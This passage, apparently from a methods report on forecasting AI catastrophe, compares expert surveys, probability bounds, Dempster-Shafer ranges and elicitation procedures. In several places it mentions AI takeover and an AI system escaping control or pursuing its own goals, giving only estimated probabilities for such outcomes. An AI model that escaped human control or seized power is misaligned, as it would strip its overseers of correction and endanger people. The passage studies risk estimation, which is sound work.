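His solution is to make two lists. An incomplete list of survival stories overstates the risk, so it gives an upper bound, while an incomplete list of destruction stories understates it and gives a lower bound. Suppose the destruction stories have a total probability of 4% and the survival stories 85%, with no overlap. The risk is then between 4% and 15%. The remaining 11% is the probability of futures that nobody has described, and the forecaster doesn't have to guess how much of it ends in destruction.

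Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives only an upper bound, and they are willing to add rival AIs as a fifth story. But they doubt that the bound is far too high. If you estimate whether a friend will come to a party by considering illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, you have probably covered most of the reasons for staying away. The arithmetic partly supports them, because an overlooked story halves the risk only if it has a 50% chance of working after all the other stories have failed.

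The comparison with a party is weak, though, because people have seen plenty of friends miss parties, but AI is much less familiar. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can specify and bound the ways a system may fail. They can't do this for the most advanced AI, which has general abilities and operates in open-ended conditions. The paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no consensus on how best to model the risk.

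### When the bounds fail

The party example from Cappelen and colleagues works only if you have estimated each reason correctly, and Dung's bounds need the same condition. People tend to give scenarios too much probability in total when they judge them separately. Overestimating the destruction scenarios makes the lower bound too high, and overestimating the survival scenarios makes the upper bound too low.

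Suppose the right probability of destruction is 5%, and a forecaster judges the listed stories with varying degrees of inflation.

| Judgement of the listed stories | Destruction stories | Survival stories | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4% | 85% | 4% to 15% |
| Somewhat inflated | 7% | 88% | 7% to 12% |
| More inflated | 9% | 93% | 9% to 7% |

The last range is impossible, and Dung suggests using such conflicts as a test for errors. But the test misses the error in the second row, because that range looks reasonable. It is narrower than the correct range and doesn't contain the right answer.

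Dung also hopes that forecasters will get more precise ranges by considering more and more concrete scenarios. This will narrow the ranges, but each scenario they judge separately is another chance to inflate the total. The test for crossed bounds also works only on one person's beliefs. Carlsmith's 5.1% is above the strong optimist's 0.01%, but this only shows that the two would disagree.

The upper bound can fail for another reason. Vredenburgh points out that a plateau might not save humanity if the danger comes from the widespread use of weaker AI. Banks became less resilient over many years before the financial crisis, though no bank set out to cause it. Similarly, AI could gradually weaken connected political, economic and military systems until a shock brings them down. The moderate optimist gives a technical plateau a 50% chance. If a tenth of those futures end in such a collapse,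 the risk rises by 5 percentage points, from the supposed upper bound of 6.25% to 11.25%.

Cappelen and colleagues answer that if AI stopped improving but still destroyed humanity, this wouldn't count as a technical plateau, because AI would have been powerful enough to destroy us. This definition keeps the bound valid, but forecasters must then give a technical plateau a lower probability than they would give to AI merely ceasing to improve.

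### A die with three unseen sides

A forecaster can leave part of their belief uncommitted, assigning it neither to catastrophe nor to its absence, as with the futures missing from both of Dung's lists. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn recommends stating this uncommitted part openly.

Lohn imagines a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. At least one side has a star and at most four do, so the chance of rolling a star lies between 1/6 and 4/6. Seeing a fourth side would narrow the range to between 2/6 and 4/6 if it had a star, or between 1/6 and 3/6 if it was blank.

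The lower figure is called Belief, and measures the evidence for a star. The upper figure is called Plausibility, and is what remains after subtracting the evidence against one. In Dempster–Shafer theory, the mathematics behind the brief, a person divides their belief into three parts that add up to 100%: C for catastrophe, N for no catastrophe, and I for ignorance. Then

Belief = C, and Plausibility = C + I = 100% − N.

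Suppose a forecaster commits 5% to an AI catastrophe and 60% to survival, and leaves 35% uncommitted. The probability of catastrophe then ranges from 5% to 40%, because anywhere from none to all of the uncommitted 35% could belong to it. The forecaster would pay at most £5 for one of the £100 tickets used earlier to define probability, if it were a ticket on catastrophe, and would want at least £40 to sell one. Someone with a single probability would have the same price for both.

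Uncommitted belief can also come from doubt about an expert. If an expert assigns 20% to catastrophe and 80% to survival, but an analyst considers the expert only 30% reliable, the analyst commits 6% to catastrophe and 24% to survival. The other 70% stays uncommitted, because an unreliable statement is not evidence for its opposite.

Lohn argues that a single probability hides such differences. In one study, a group of worried forecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. He shows that both groups could have had the same Belief in extinction, 0.05%, if the sceptics saw much more evidence against it. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the groups whether it was true of them. Their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for extinction.

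Probability can still deal with ignorance in the die example. Someone who thinks each unseen side has a one-in-three chance of being a star can give the next roll a 1/3 probability of landing on one, which is also Lohn's estimate. But the forecaster has to decide how to divide the uncommitted probability between the outcomes, and the answer can depend heavily on that choice. With 5% for catastrophe, 60% for survival and 35% uncommitted, three ways of dividing the 35% give the following results.

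| How the forecaster shares out the 35% | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the committed belief, as Lohn does | 7.7% |
| Half to catastrophe and half to survival | 22.5% |
| Equally among four kinds of catastrophe and one kind of survival | 33% |

The second and third rows follow a rule by Philippe Smets, which *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) mentions as a way to use such beliefs in decisions. The rule divides uncommitted belief equally among the cases, so the number of scenarios affects the answer again. The range, however, stays at 5% to 40% no matter how finely one divides the catastrophes. This is an advantage of using a range, although in experiments the ranges people gave still changed with the list of cases.

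### Two experts, several answers

Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and their evidence is independent. Lohn shows that the combined estimate depends on what they think about the remaining 85% and 80%.

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
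| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

In the first row, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so their reasons for expecting it reinforce each other and give a combined 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. In the other rows, the evidence against catastrophe is stronger, and combining the experts' evidence strengthens that side instead. Dempster's rule discards cases where the experts contradict each other and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts them as ignorance.

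The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that discarding contradictions can have bizarre results. Suppose one expert assigns a 99% probability to a rogue AI killing everyone and 1% to an engineered virus doing so. Another assigns 99% to no catastrophe and 1% to the virus. Dempster's rule then makes the virus certain, because it is the only outcome that both experts consider possible.

Lohn acknowledges such problems and warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always lower and upper bounds on a probability when someone combines conflicting evidence. AI experts have also read many of the same papers, so treating their views as independent would count that evidence twice. For experts who share evidence, Lohn uses a kind of averaging called logarithmic pooling, which gives a result between their individual views.

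### Deciding with a range

A range of 5% to 40% is precise enough for some decisions. It justifies a precaution that is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 1%, and rules out one that is worthwhile only above 50%. If the threshold is 20%, the range doesn't determine whether to take the precaution, but it does show that more research could change the decision, which a single estimate of 22.5% would not show.

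If the decision can't wait, a government could use the upper figure and prepare for a 40% risk. This is cautious, but it can lead to stronger policies simply because little is known. Someone who knows nothing about a danger has a range of 0% to 100%, so the rule would treat even a far-fetched disaster as certain. Lohn notes that high Plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policies on AI. Before adopting such a policy, a government should check how much of the figure comes from evidence, and whether the policy has poorly understood dangers of its own.

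A cautious rule must also specify what counts as one decision. Vredenburgh observes that each new AI system may add too little risk to justify stopping it, even if all the systems together add far too much. If 200 systems each carried an independent 0.1% risk, a regulator who considered them one at a time might approve them all, even though the combined risk would be about 18%.

The main drawback of a range is that it may leave options unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes this from finding two options equally good. Making one of two equally good policies slightly cheaper would settle the choice, but a small discount doesn't help when one policy is much better at a 5% risk and the other is much better at 40%.

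The encyclopedia also explains why ranges can leave out useful information. Suppose an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing blue is somewhere between 0 and 2/3, and so is the chance of drawing yellow. The two chances always add up to 2/3, but the ranges alone don't show this. Anyone who gives separate ranges for AI misuse and loss of control should therefore also say how the two risks are related.

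Adam Elga, a philosopher, objects that ranges give poor guidance when choices come one after another. Suppose your range for an event is 30% to 70%. One bet wins £15 if the event happens and loses £10 if it doesn't. A second bet loses £10 if the event happens and wins £15 if it doesn't. Either bet could be bad on its own, so you might refuse both, although taking both guarantees a profit of £5. Chandler disputes Elga's argument in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. People who know that both bets are coming can plan for them together, but governments seldom know which choices about AI they will face next. Bradley, who favours ranges and has applied them to climate policy, was also largely negative about how much they help with decisions under such severe uncertainty.

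Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Experts may answer the new questions less accurately, since they have had more practice with probabilities. Testing this would require enough AI catastrophes to compare with the experts' answers, which Lohn hopes will never happen.

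## Why can two published estimates of AI catastrophe not simply be compared?

In the summer of 2026, two groups of experts appeared to disagree by a factor of about seventy on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the MIT-led Delphi study that Scribner's explainer drew on. In that study, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, and the highest probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The median expert in that wave put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%.

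Two estimates conflict only if no coherent person could hold both. Someone could coherently give a high probability that AI does a lot of damage and a very low probability that it kills a tenth of humanity. Before calling a difference between two estimates a disagreement, we need to check whether they have the same outcome, deadline, assumptions about policy and AI progress, answer format, and kind of respondents, and whether each published figure is a mean or a median.

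Three other surveys differ on these points too. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gives the answers of 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience of a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, but their survey is now mostly of historical interest.

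| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Assumption | Answer format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from one kind of risk | 2030 | No new AI-specific precautions | 100 points spread over five levels | Mean 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |
| The same experts | The same | 2030 | Pragmatic precautions | The same | Mean 12% for the same risk |
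| AI experts on LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | An event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | None | A probability | Median 62% |
| The same panel | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030; 2050 | None | A probability | Median 0.3%; 2% |
| The same panel | The same | 2030; 2050 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | A probability | Median 1%; 5% |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | None | A probability | Median 25%, mean 34% |
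| Harvard audience, before the talk (Kestin and Soares) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | One of seven ranges | Median in the 40–60% range |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | None | None | A probability | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

The last two rows cover the same outcome because Kestin and Soares took their question from the 2023 survey, yet one median is about ten times the other. Kestin and Soares mention several possible reasons. Their respondents had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, were told to assume that nobody would interfere with the companies, and picked a range instead of writing a number. AI had also advanced a good deal since 2023. All of these changed at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

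### What counts as disempowerment

The AI safety leaders answered the same question but had different events in mind. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought the future might not be bad even then. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. A third asked how much control most of us have over our time even now. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and some of that spread must come from different interpretations of "disempowerment".

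In the comments on the survey, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to extinction. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction by this route. That figure covers takeovers in the next ten years but extinctions up to 300 years after the takeover, because Greenblatt's estimate allows that long.

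A precise definition solves this problem but may leave out outcomes that people fear. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptical and worried forecasters agreed to define existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people are alive or world output is below $1 trillion a year. One reader objected that this covers only about a quarter of his probability of existential catastrophe from AI, because he doesn't see why the economy would collapse after a takeover. Someone who shares his view and gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance would have to answer about 5% under the agreed definition.

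An estimate also needs to define when a catastrophe counts as caused by AI. LEAP asked about catastrophes from any source and about those that AI directly causes. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI. Experts who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without AI is hard to imagine. Others considered the dangers that don't come from AI substantial. Two people could therefore expect the same wars and epidemics but give different probabilities for an AI catastrophe.

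### How much the threshold explains

The Delphi study and LEAP set very different thresholds for catastrophe. LEAP defines it as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years. The Delphi study's top level of severity starts at a million deaths, about an eight-hundredth of that. Its scale covers ten areas of harm, and an event can reach the top level without any deaths. A collapse of infrastructure across several countries, a global loss of privacy or a permanent authoritarian regime is enough, and so is a financial loss of $100 billion, which Carlsmith compares to a little over half the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

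Small losses may also add up to $100 billion without any single disaster. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cost more than that each year. One expert in the study, discussing AI systems that work worse for some groups of people, added up losses "across the global economy". If AI progress is slow, LEAP's median expert expects Americans and others to report cybercrime losses of $25 billion to the FBI in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Filling in the missing years evenly gives about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI were responsible for three-fifths of that, online crime alone would reach the Delphi's $100 billion threshold for catastrophe.

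LEAP also asked a question with a much lower threshold, which makes a better comparison. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Assuming that such an event happens, experts thought there was a 50% chance of it happening by 2035 and apparently a 25% chance by 2031. The chance of an event by 2031 is then

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%.

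The same calculation gives 17.5% for the superforecasters, whose median for 2050 was 70%. This calculation is only a rough guide, because multiplying two medians may not give the median of the forecasters' individual products. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary is also not entirely clear about whether the 25% assumes that an event happens by 2050. If it doesn't, the probability by 2031 is 25%.

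The same panel's estimate rises from 0.3% to about 16% when the threshold is lower and the forecast covers one more year. That is a factor of about 52, and the Delphi's 21.5% is only 1.4 times higher than 16%. Most of the seventyfold gap between 0.3% and 21.5% therefore comes from differences in the question rather than different views about AI.

The remaining difference is harder to interpret. Two facts suggest that the Delphi experts are really more worried. LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths is much lower than the Delphi's million, so any single event that reached the Delphi's threshold for deaths or money would also count for LEAP. LEAP's 16% also covers every kind of AI-driven event, while the Delphi's 21.5% covers only one of 24 kinds of risk. But only the Delphi counts losses that build up slowly, and the collapse of democracy or privacy, so a person could give its outcome the higher probability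 without being inconsistent.

The rest of the difference might arise because the Delphi figures are means and the LEAP figures are medians. A few very high estimates raise a mean much more than a median. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. The mean was 1.36 times the median among the AI safety leaders and 3.2 times the median in the 2023 survey. If the first ratio held for the Delphi answers, their mean of 21.5% would imply a median of about 16%, the same as LEAP's. With the second ratio, the median would be under 7%. Saeri and colleagues write that their experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, so the median could well be lower than the mean.

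### Eighteen domains at 10%

The most widely quoted result of the Delphi is that 18 of its 24 domains had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. If one person held all these beliefs, they should expect catastrophic harm in at least 1.8 domains on average. That sum isn't the probability of a catastrophe, because a probability can't exceed 100%. The same disaster could also count in several domains.

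If the domains were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup> ≈ 85%.

If the catastrophes overlapped completely, so that a catastrophe in any domain was also one in the domain with the highest probability, the probability of at least one would be 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their result as a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask for that probability and think the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

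The domains, as defined, overlap considerably. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers what the AI can do, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the AI's own goals. The study acknowledges that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, although one of its appendices describes the list as designed to have no overlaps. Other domains are causes of harm. "Competitive dynamics" is a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, and "governance failure" is regulation that doesn't keep up. If a company hurries out a model under pressure from rivals, regulators miss the danger, and a terrorist uses the model to design a virus, that single catastrophe could count in four domains.

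Catastrophes in separately defined domains can still have a common cause. Suppose there is a 15% chance that AI development goes badly in general, and that each of the 18 domains has a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does and a 3% chance if it doesn't. Every domain then has about a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 51%. Under other assumptions, that chance could be almost anywhere between 21.5% and 100%, so the study's domain figures can't determine it.

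The experts also judged only the domains they knew about. Of the 272, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 34 in environmental harm. The 24 averages therefore combine the beliefs of different groups, and the full list may not resemble any one expert's views. Specialists may worry more than others about their own subject. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns from the whole list, but only twentieth by specialists' severity ratings.

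### Do five levels pull answers towards 20%?

For each risk, the Delphi experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert with no opinion might put 20 points on each. Partition dependence, the tendency to give categories equal shares, may therefore have raised the probabilities for catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues did not test this by comparing different numbers of levels.

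If the pull followed the earlier mixture of 30% equal shares and 70% real belief, an expert who believed that catastrophe had a 2% probability would answer 7.4%, and one who believed 5.7% would answer 10%. An expert who believed 22% would answer 21.4%. The format would therefore affect the claim that 18 domains reach 10% much more than the highest estimate, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues also say that 10% is only a reference level, and that small changes to the definitions could move individual domains across it.

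The results suggest that the pull toward equal shares is not overwhelming. Equal shares would give an average severity of exactly 3 on the five-point scale, but the five most severe risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49. The experts also responded to the scenario, lowering the probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics from 16.6% to 7% when they assumed pragmatic precautions. A 35% weight on equal shares would produce 7% by itself, so the average weight for this risk was at most 35%, and probably a good deal lower.

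The 2023 survey of AI researchers provides another check. One question asked them to assume that AI could outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the result that 38% of respondents gave at least 10% to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The other 62% therefore gave it less than 10%, when an equal split would have given it 20%. But extinction is easier to reject than a loss of $100 billion, so the Delphi experts may have had weaker opinions and drifted further toward an equal split.

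Researchers could settle this by giving half the experts a scale with separate levels for one million, 10 million and 800 million deaths. The extra levels should not change the estimated chance of more than a million deaths, but if the experts are prone to partition dependence, their probabilities for these levels would add up to a higher total. Their estimates for the highest level could also be compared directly with LEAP's.

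Other formats can have far larger effects. In a survey of the public connected with the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version and about 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds and gave different examples of probabilities. The Harvard event used seven ranges, the lowest of which covered everything under 5%, so someone who thought the risk was one in a million would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 4%.

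Some surveys don't collect numerical estimates. For *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology asked national security professionals to compare the probability of an AI catastrophe with their own threshold for deciding whether to keep pushing for American leadership in AI. In the survey, 61% put the probability at or above their threshold. That group could include both someone with a threshold of 1% and someone with a threshold of 30%. The result may be useful to a policymaker, but nobody can convert it into an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

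### The AI researchers of 2023

In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. They asked about extinction in several ways. One group of 1,321 researchers gave a median probability of 5% for "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another group gave a median of 10% for human inability to control advanced AI causing the same result.

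The second median shouldn't be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way for AI advances to cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, so this doesn't mean that any individual researcher was incoherent. But both groups came from the same population, so the difference probably comes from the wording or from chance.

The second wording supplies a cause, "human inability to control", whereas someone who reads about "future AI advances" has to think of a way for them to end in extinction and may not think of many. That would fit the experiments in which a more specific description raised people's estimates. Rounding may exaggerate the effect. People mostly answer with round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%, so when the middle of a group is near the boundary between answers of 5% and 10%, a few different answers can double the median. A third version limited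 the question to the next 100 years, and its median was 5%, the same as with no deadline.

Reports of the survey often combine its results with figures that measure something else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the survey's 38% beside two other figures. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio spoke of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The 38% is a share of respondents, while the other two figures are probabilities. Bengio and Amodei also described different outcomes, and neither quotation includes a deadline. All three figures support the paper's point that well-informed people take the danger seriously, but they don't measure the same risk.

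No survey in 2026 seems to have asked a similar sample the same questions as in 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. Their answer depends on what they think would be lost in a slowdown as well as on how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% might want to stop, and one who puts it at 10% might want to continue for the sake of medical advances. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave extinction at least a 10% chance and called that "ridiculously high", but one researcher's figure can't show whether the median has moved since 2023.

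### Whose opinions the number describes

The organisers of the safety leaders' survey acknowledge that people who attend a summit on existential risk have mostly decided already that the risk deserves their attention. A reader who posts as titotal added that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders, so the survey probably also understates how much experts disagree about timing. Another critic complained that the invitations favoured one cluster of opinion, which he guessed accounts for about 30% of thinking on the subject. He also objected that the organisers had pointed attendees to memos by prominent people in that cluster. The organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

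The Delphi has a similar problem. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They also note that they recruited specialists instead of forecasters with a record of accuracy. That choice was reasonable, since a generalist may know little about, for example, how several AI agents could fail together. But a difference between the Delphi's estimates and a forecasting panel's can come from who was recruited as well as from what they were asked.

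Estimates can differ even when they come from similar people. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports the answers of 44 people, mostly from organisations whose staff had published earlier estimates. One reader expected the results to be close to those estimates and was surprised that they ranked around fourth highest of about fifteen. People who publish an estimate may differ from colleagues who give one only when asked.

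Some people's estimates can change quickly, as they did at the Harvard event. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after a 13-minute talk, a longer conversation with Kestin and audience questions, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of those who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% chose a higher range the second time and nobody chose a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two chose a lower range and none chose a higher one. Kestin raised counterarguments, but Soares was the only guest, and the same audience might have lowered its estimates after hearing from a sceptic instead.

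### Slow progress and rapid progress

LEAP makes one common hidden assumption visible by asking for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities for a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity:

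| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for the two later dates but too low for 2030. Two experts who agreed on every figure in the table could still give very different overall probabilities (for 2100, perhaps 9% and 3%) if one expected rapid progress and the other didn't.

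The ratio doesn't measure exactly how much danger a slowdown would remove. A world with rapid progress may differ in other ways, such as weaker regulation or fiercer rivalry between countries, and forecasters may include those differences in their answers. But in their comments, both optimists and pessimists said that speed itself raises the risk, because it gives governments and society less time to adapt.

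Combining the two columns requires a probability of rapid progress. LEAP asked experts what percentage of its own panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of what had happened. The average expert's forecast of that share was 23%. LEAP's first report described this figure as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, which is a different quantity.

Suppose two forecasters are asked what percentage of a panel will describe AI progress as "rapid". The first expects the panellists to agree, and sees a 23% chance that they all choose "rapid". The second is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Both would answer 23%, though the second gives rapid progress no chance. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, described this problem, and the Forecasting Research Institute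 revised its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*. A later question, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asks instead for the probability of a single event, that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists.

The old reading's apparent support from the arithmetic may be a coincidence. Giving rapid progress a 24% weight and slow progress the rest turns 1% and 0.08% into LEAP's overall 0.3% by 2030, and a 25% weight produces its 2% by 2050. Both weights are close to 23%, but the calculation leaves out LEAP's moderate scenario, and medians don't have to combine in this way.

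### If nobody acts

An estimate can also depend on what governments and companies do about the danger. The Delphi's business-as-usual scenario assumes that they take no additional precautions specific to AI. In this scenario, 18 domains were at 10% or more. When the experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions, only five domains stayed above 10%. The probability for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and the probability for AI systems pursuing their own goals fell by about eight points to 9%. Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only briefly, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

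To turn the two scenarios into a forecast, a reader has to estimate how likely the precautions are to be taken. Someone who gives them an even chance would put the probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at about 17%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the general public, introduces the result with the phrase "under current trajectories". Readers could easily take this to mean the path the world is actually on, including laws that governments are about to pass, although the summary defines the scenario correctly further down.

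The Harvard question asked people to largely disregard the possibility of protective government action, but LEAP's main questions did not, so its forecasters had to allow for whatever response they expected. Some thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert also saw a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

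Suppose two people agree that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if nobody acts and 4% if governments do, and that governments have a 50% chance of acting. One wants to warn the public and says 20%, while the other is asked to predict the future and says 12%. People seldom make clear in public which kind of number they are giving. It is unclear from Hubinger's post, for example, whether his 10% is a forecast that already allows for new safety measures or a warning about what happens without them.

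The assumption can also go out of date quickly. On 12 June 2026, two days after LEAP's survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. LEAP could not count this as a restriction on release because the models were already out. But it was arguably the kind of new precaution that the Delphi study's business-as-usual scenario rules out, and it came the month the study appeared.

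## Which elicitation methods help, and how much disagreement remains?

Elicitation means getting people to state their beliefs as probabilities. Two people's answers to the same question may differ because of how it was asked, and a good procedure catches some errors before anyone compares the answers.

### A procedure for one forecaster

These steps follow from the experiments on fault trees, missing hunters and unpacking.

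1. Write down the outcome, the deadline and what it means for AI to cause the outcome. Say whether the estimate should allow for what governments may do. Otherwise a forecaster can drift from one question to another halfway through.
2. Ask for a single probability for the whole outcome before mentioning any scenario. A list can change people's answers, and afterwards nobody can find out what they would have said without it.
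3. Ask the forecaster to list separate scenarios that end in the outcome, give each a probability, and then give one to "some other way". Forecasters should write their own lists, because an interviewer's examples can push the answers up or down. They should also spend a few minutes looking for something that belongs under "some other way", since people give too little probability to cases they can't picture.
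4. Ask for the good outcomes in the same detail, because detail on only one side tends to inflate that side.
5. Compare the sum of the catastrophe scenarios with the first answer, and the sum of all the cases with 100%.
6. If the figures conflict, ask for the reasons behind each one and change whichever has the weaker reasons.

Suppose a forecaster called Ruth wants to estimate the probability that AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2050. She first gives an overall estimate of 3%, then considers the possible scenarios one by one.

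| Case | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes control and kills at least 10% | 4% | 2% |
| People use AI to make a weapon that does | 3% | 1.5% |
| AI starts a war that does | 2% | 0.5% |
| Some other way | 2% | 1% |
| **All catastrophes** | **11%** | **5%** |
| AI never becomes powerful enough | 35% | 30% |
| Powerful AI turns out to be easy to control | 35% | 30% |
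| It is hard to control, but precautions work | 25% | 22% |
| Precautions fail, but fewer than 10% die | 10% | 8% |
| Some other way | 5% | 5% |
| **All good outcomes** | **110%** | **95%** |

Her first answers add up to 121%. Dividing them all by 1.21 would put catastrophe at 9.1%, but that assumes she exaggerated every probability by the same proportion. She can exaggerate a small probability by a much larger factor than a large one. Her catastrophe scenarios add up to 3.7 times the probability she gave for catastrophe as a whole, while the good outcomes add up to only 1.13 times the 97% she had left for them.

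So she looks at her reasons instead. When she said 3%, she was thinking only of an AI that escapes control. She had forgotten about weapons and wars, so 3% is probably too low. But her estimates for several of the parts are too high. She had counted wars in which generals merely ask an AI for advice, which her definition excludes, and engineered epidemics that would kill far fewer than 800 million people. Her 4% for an escaped AI meant that about one in sixteen futures with sufficiently powerful AI would end that way. She now thinks one in thirty is closer, which gives about 2%. She can't name anything under "some other way", but she keeps 1% there because she has just seen how easily she forgets things.

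Ruth ends at 5%. Someone else with the same 3% and 11% might have had all these dangers in mind from the start, and given each part a few per cent only because that seemed about right. That person should keep the 3% and lower the parts. It would be a mistake for either of them to average the two numbers to 7% unless they had reasons to support that figure.

Showing people what their answers imply can help. Stan Pinsent, commenting on a Forecasting Research Institute post, gave the example of someone who puts the probability of extinction from all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8%. An interviewer could point out that natural pandemics would then account for 80% of the biological risk, and ask whether the person believes that.

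The procedure makes Ruth's probabilities coherent, but not necessarily accurate. Working through scenarios did not make Tetlock's political experts more accurate. Asking for the overall probability first may also pull the later answers towards it. A survey with enough respondents could ask half of them the questions in the opposite order and measure the effect.

### Very small probabilities

Elicitation is harder when someone's estimate is far below 1%, because the question itself changes the estimate. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but tend to give them too much weight when asked to think about them.

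One remedy is to ask for a comparison. An interviewer might say that a person's lifetime chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000, and ask whether an AI catastrophe is more or less likely. If the answer is "more", the next comparison can be with something more common. Pinsent suggests asking first for the order of magnitude (say, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000) and then narrowing the range, which doesn't require a sense of how common lightning deaths are.

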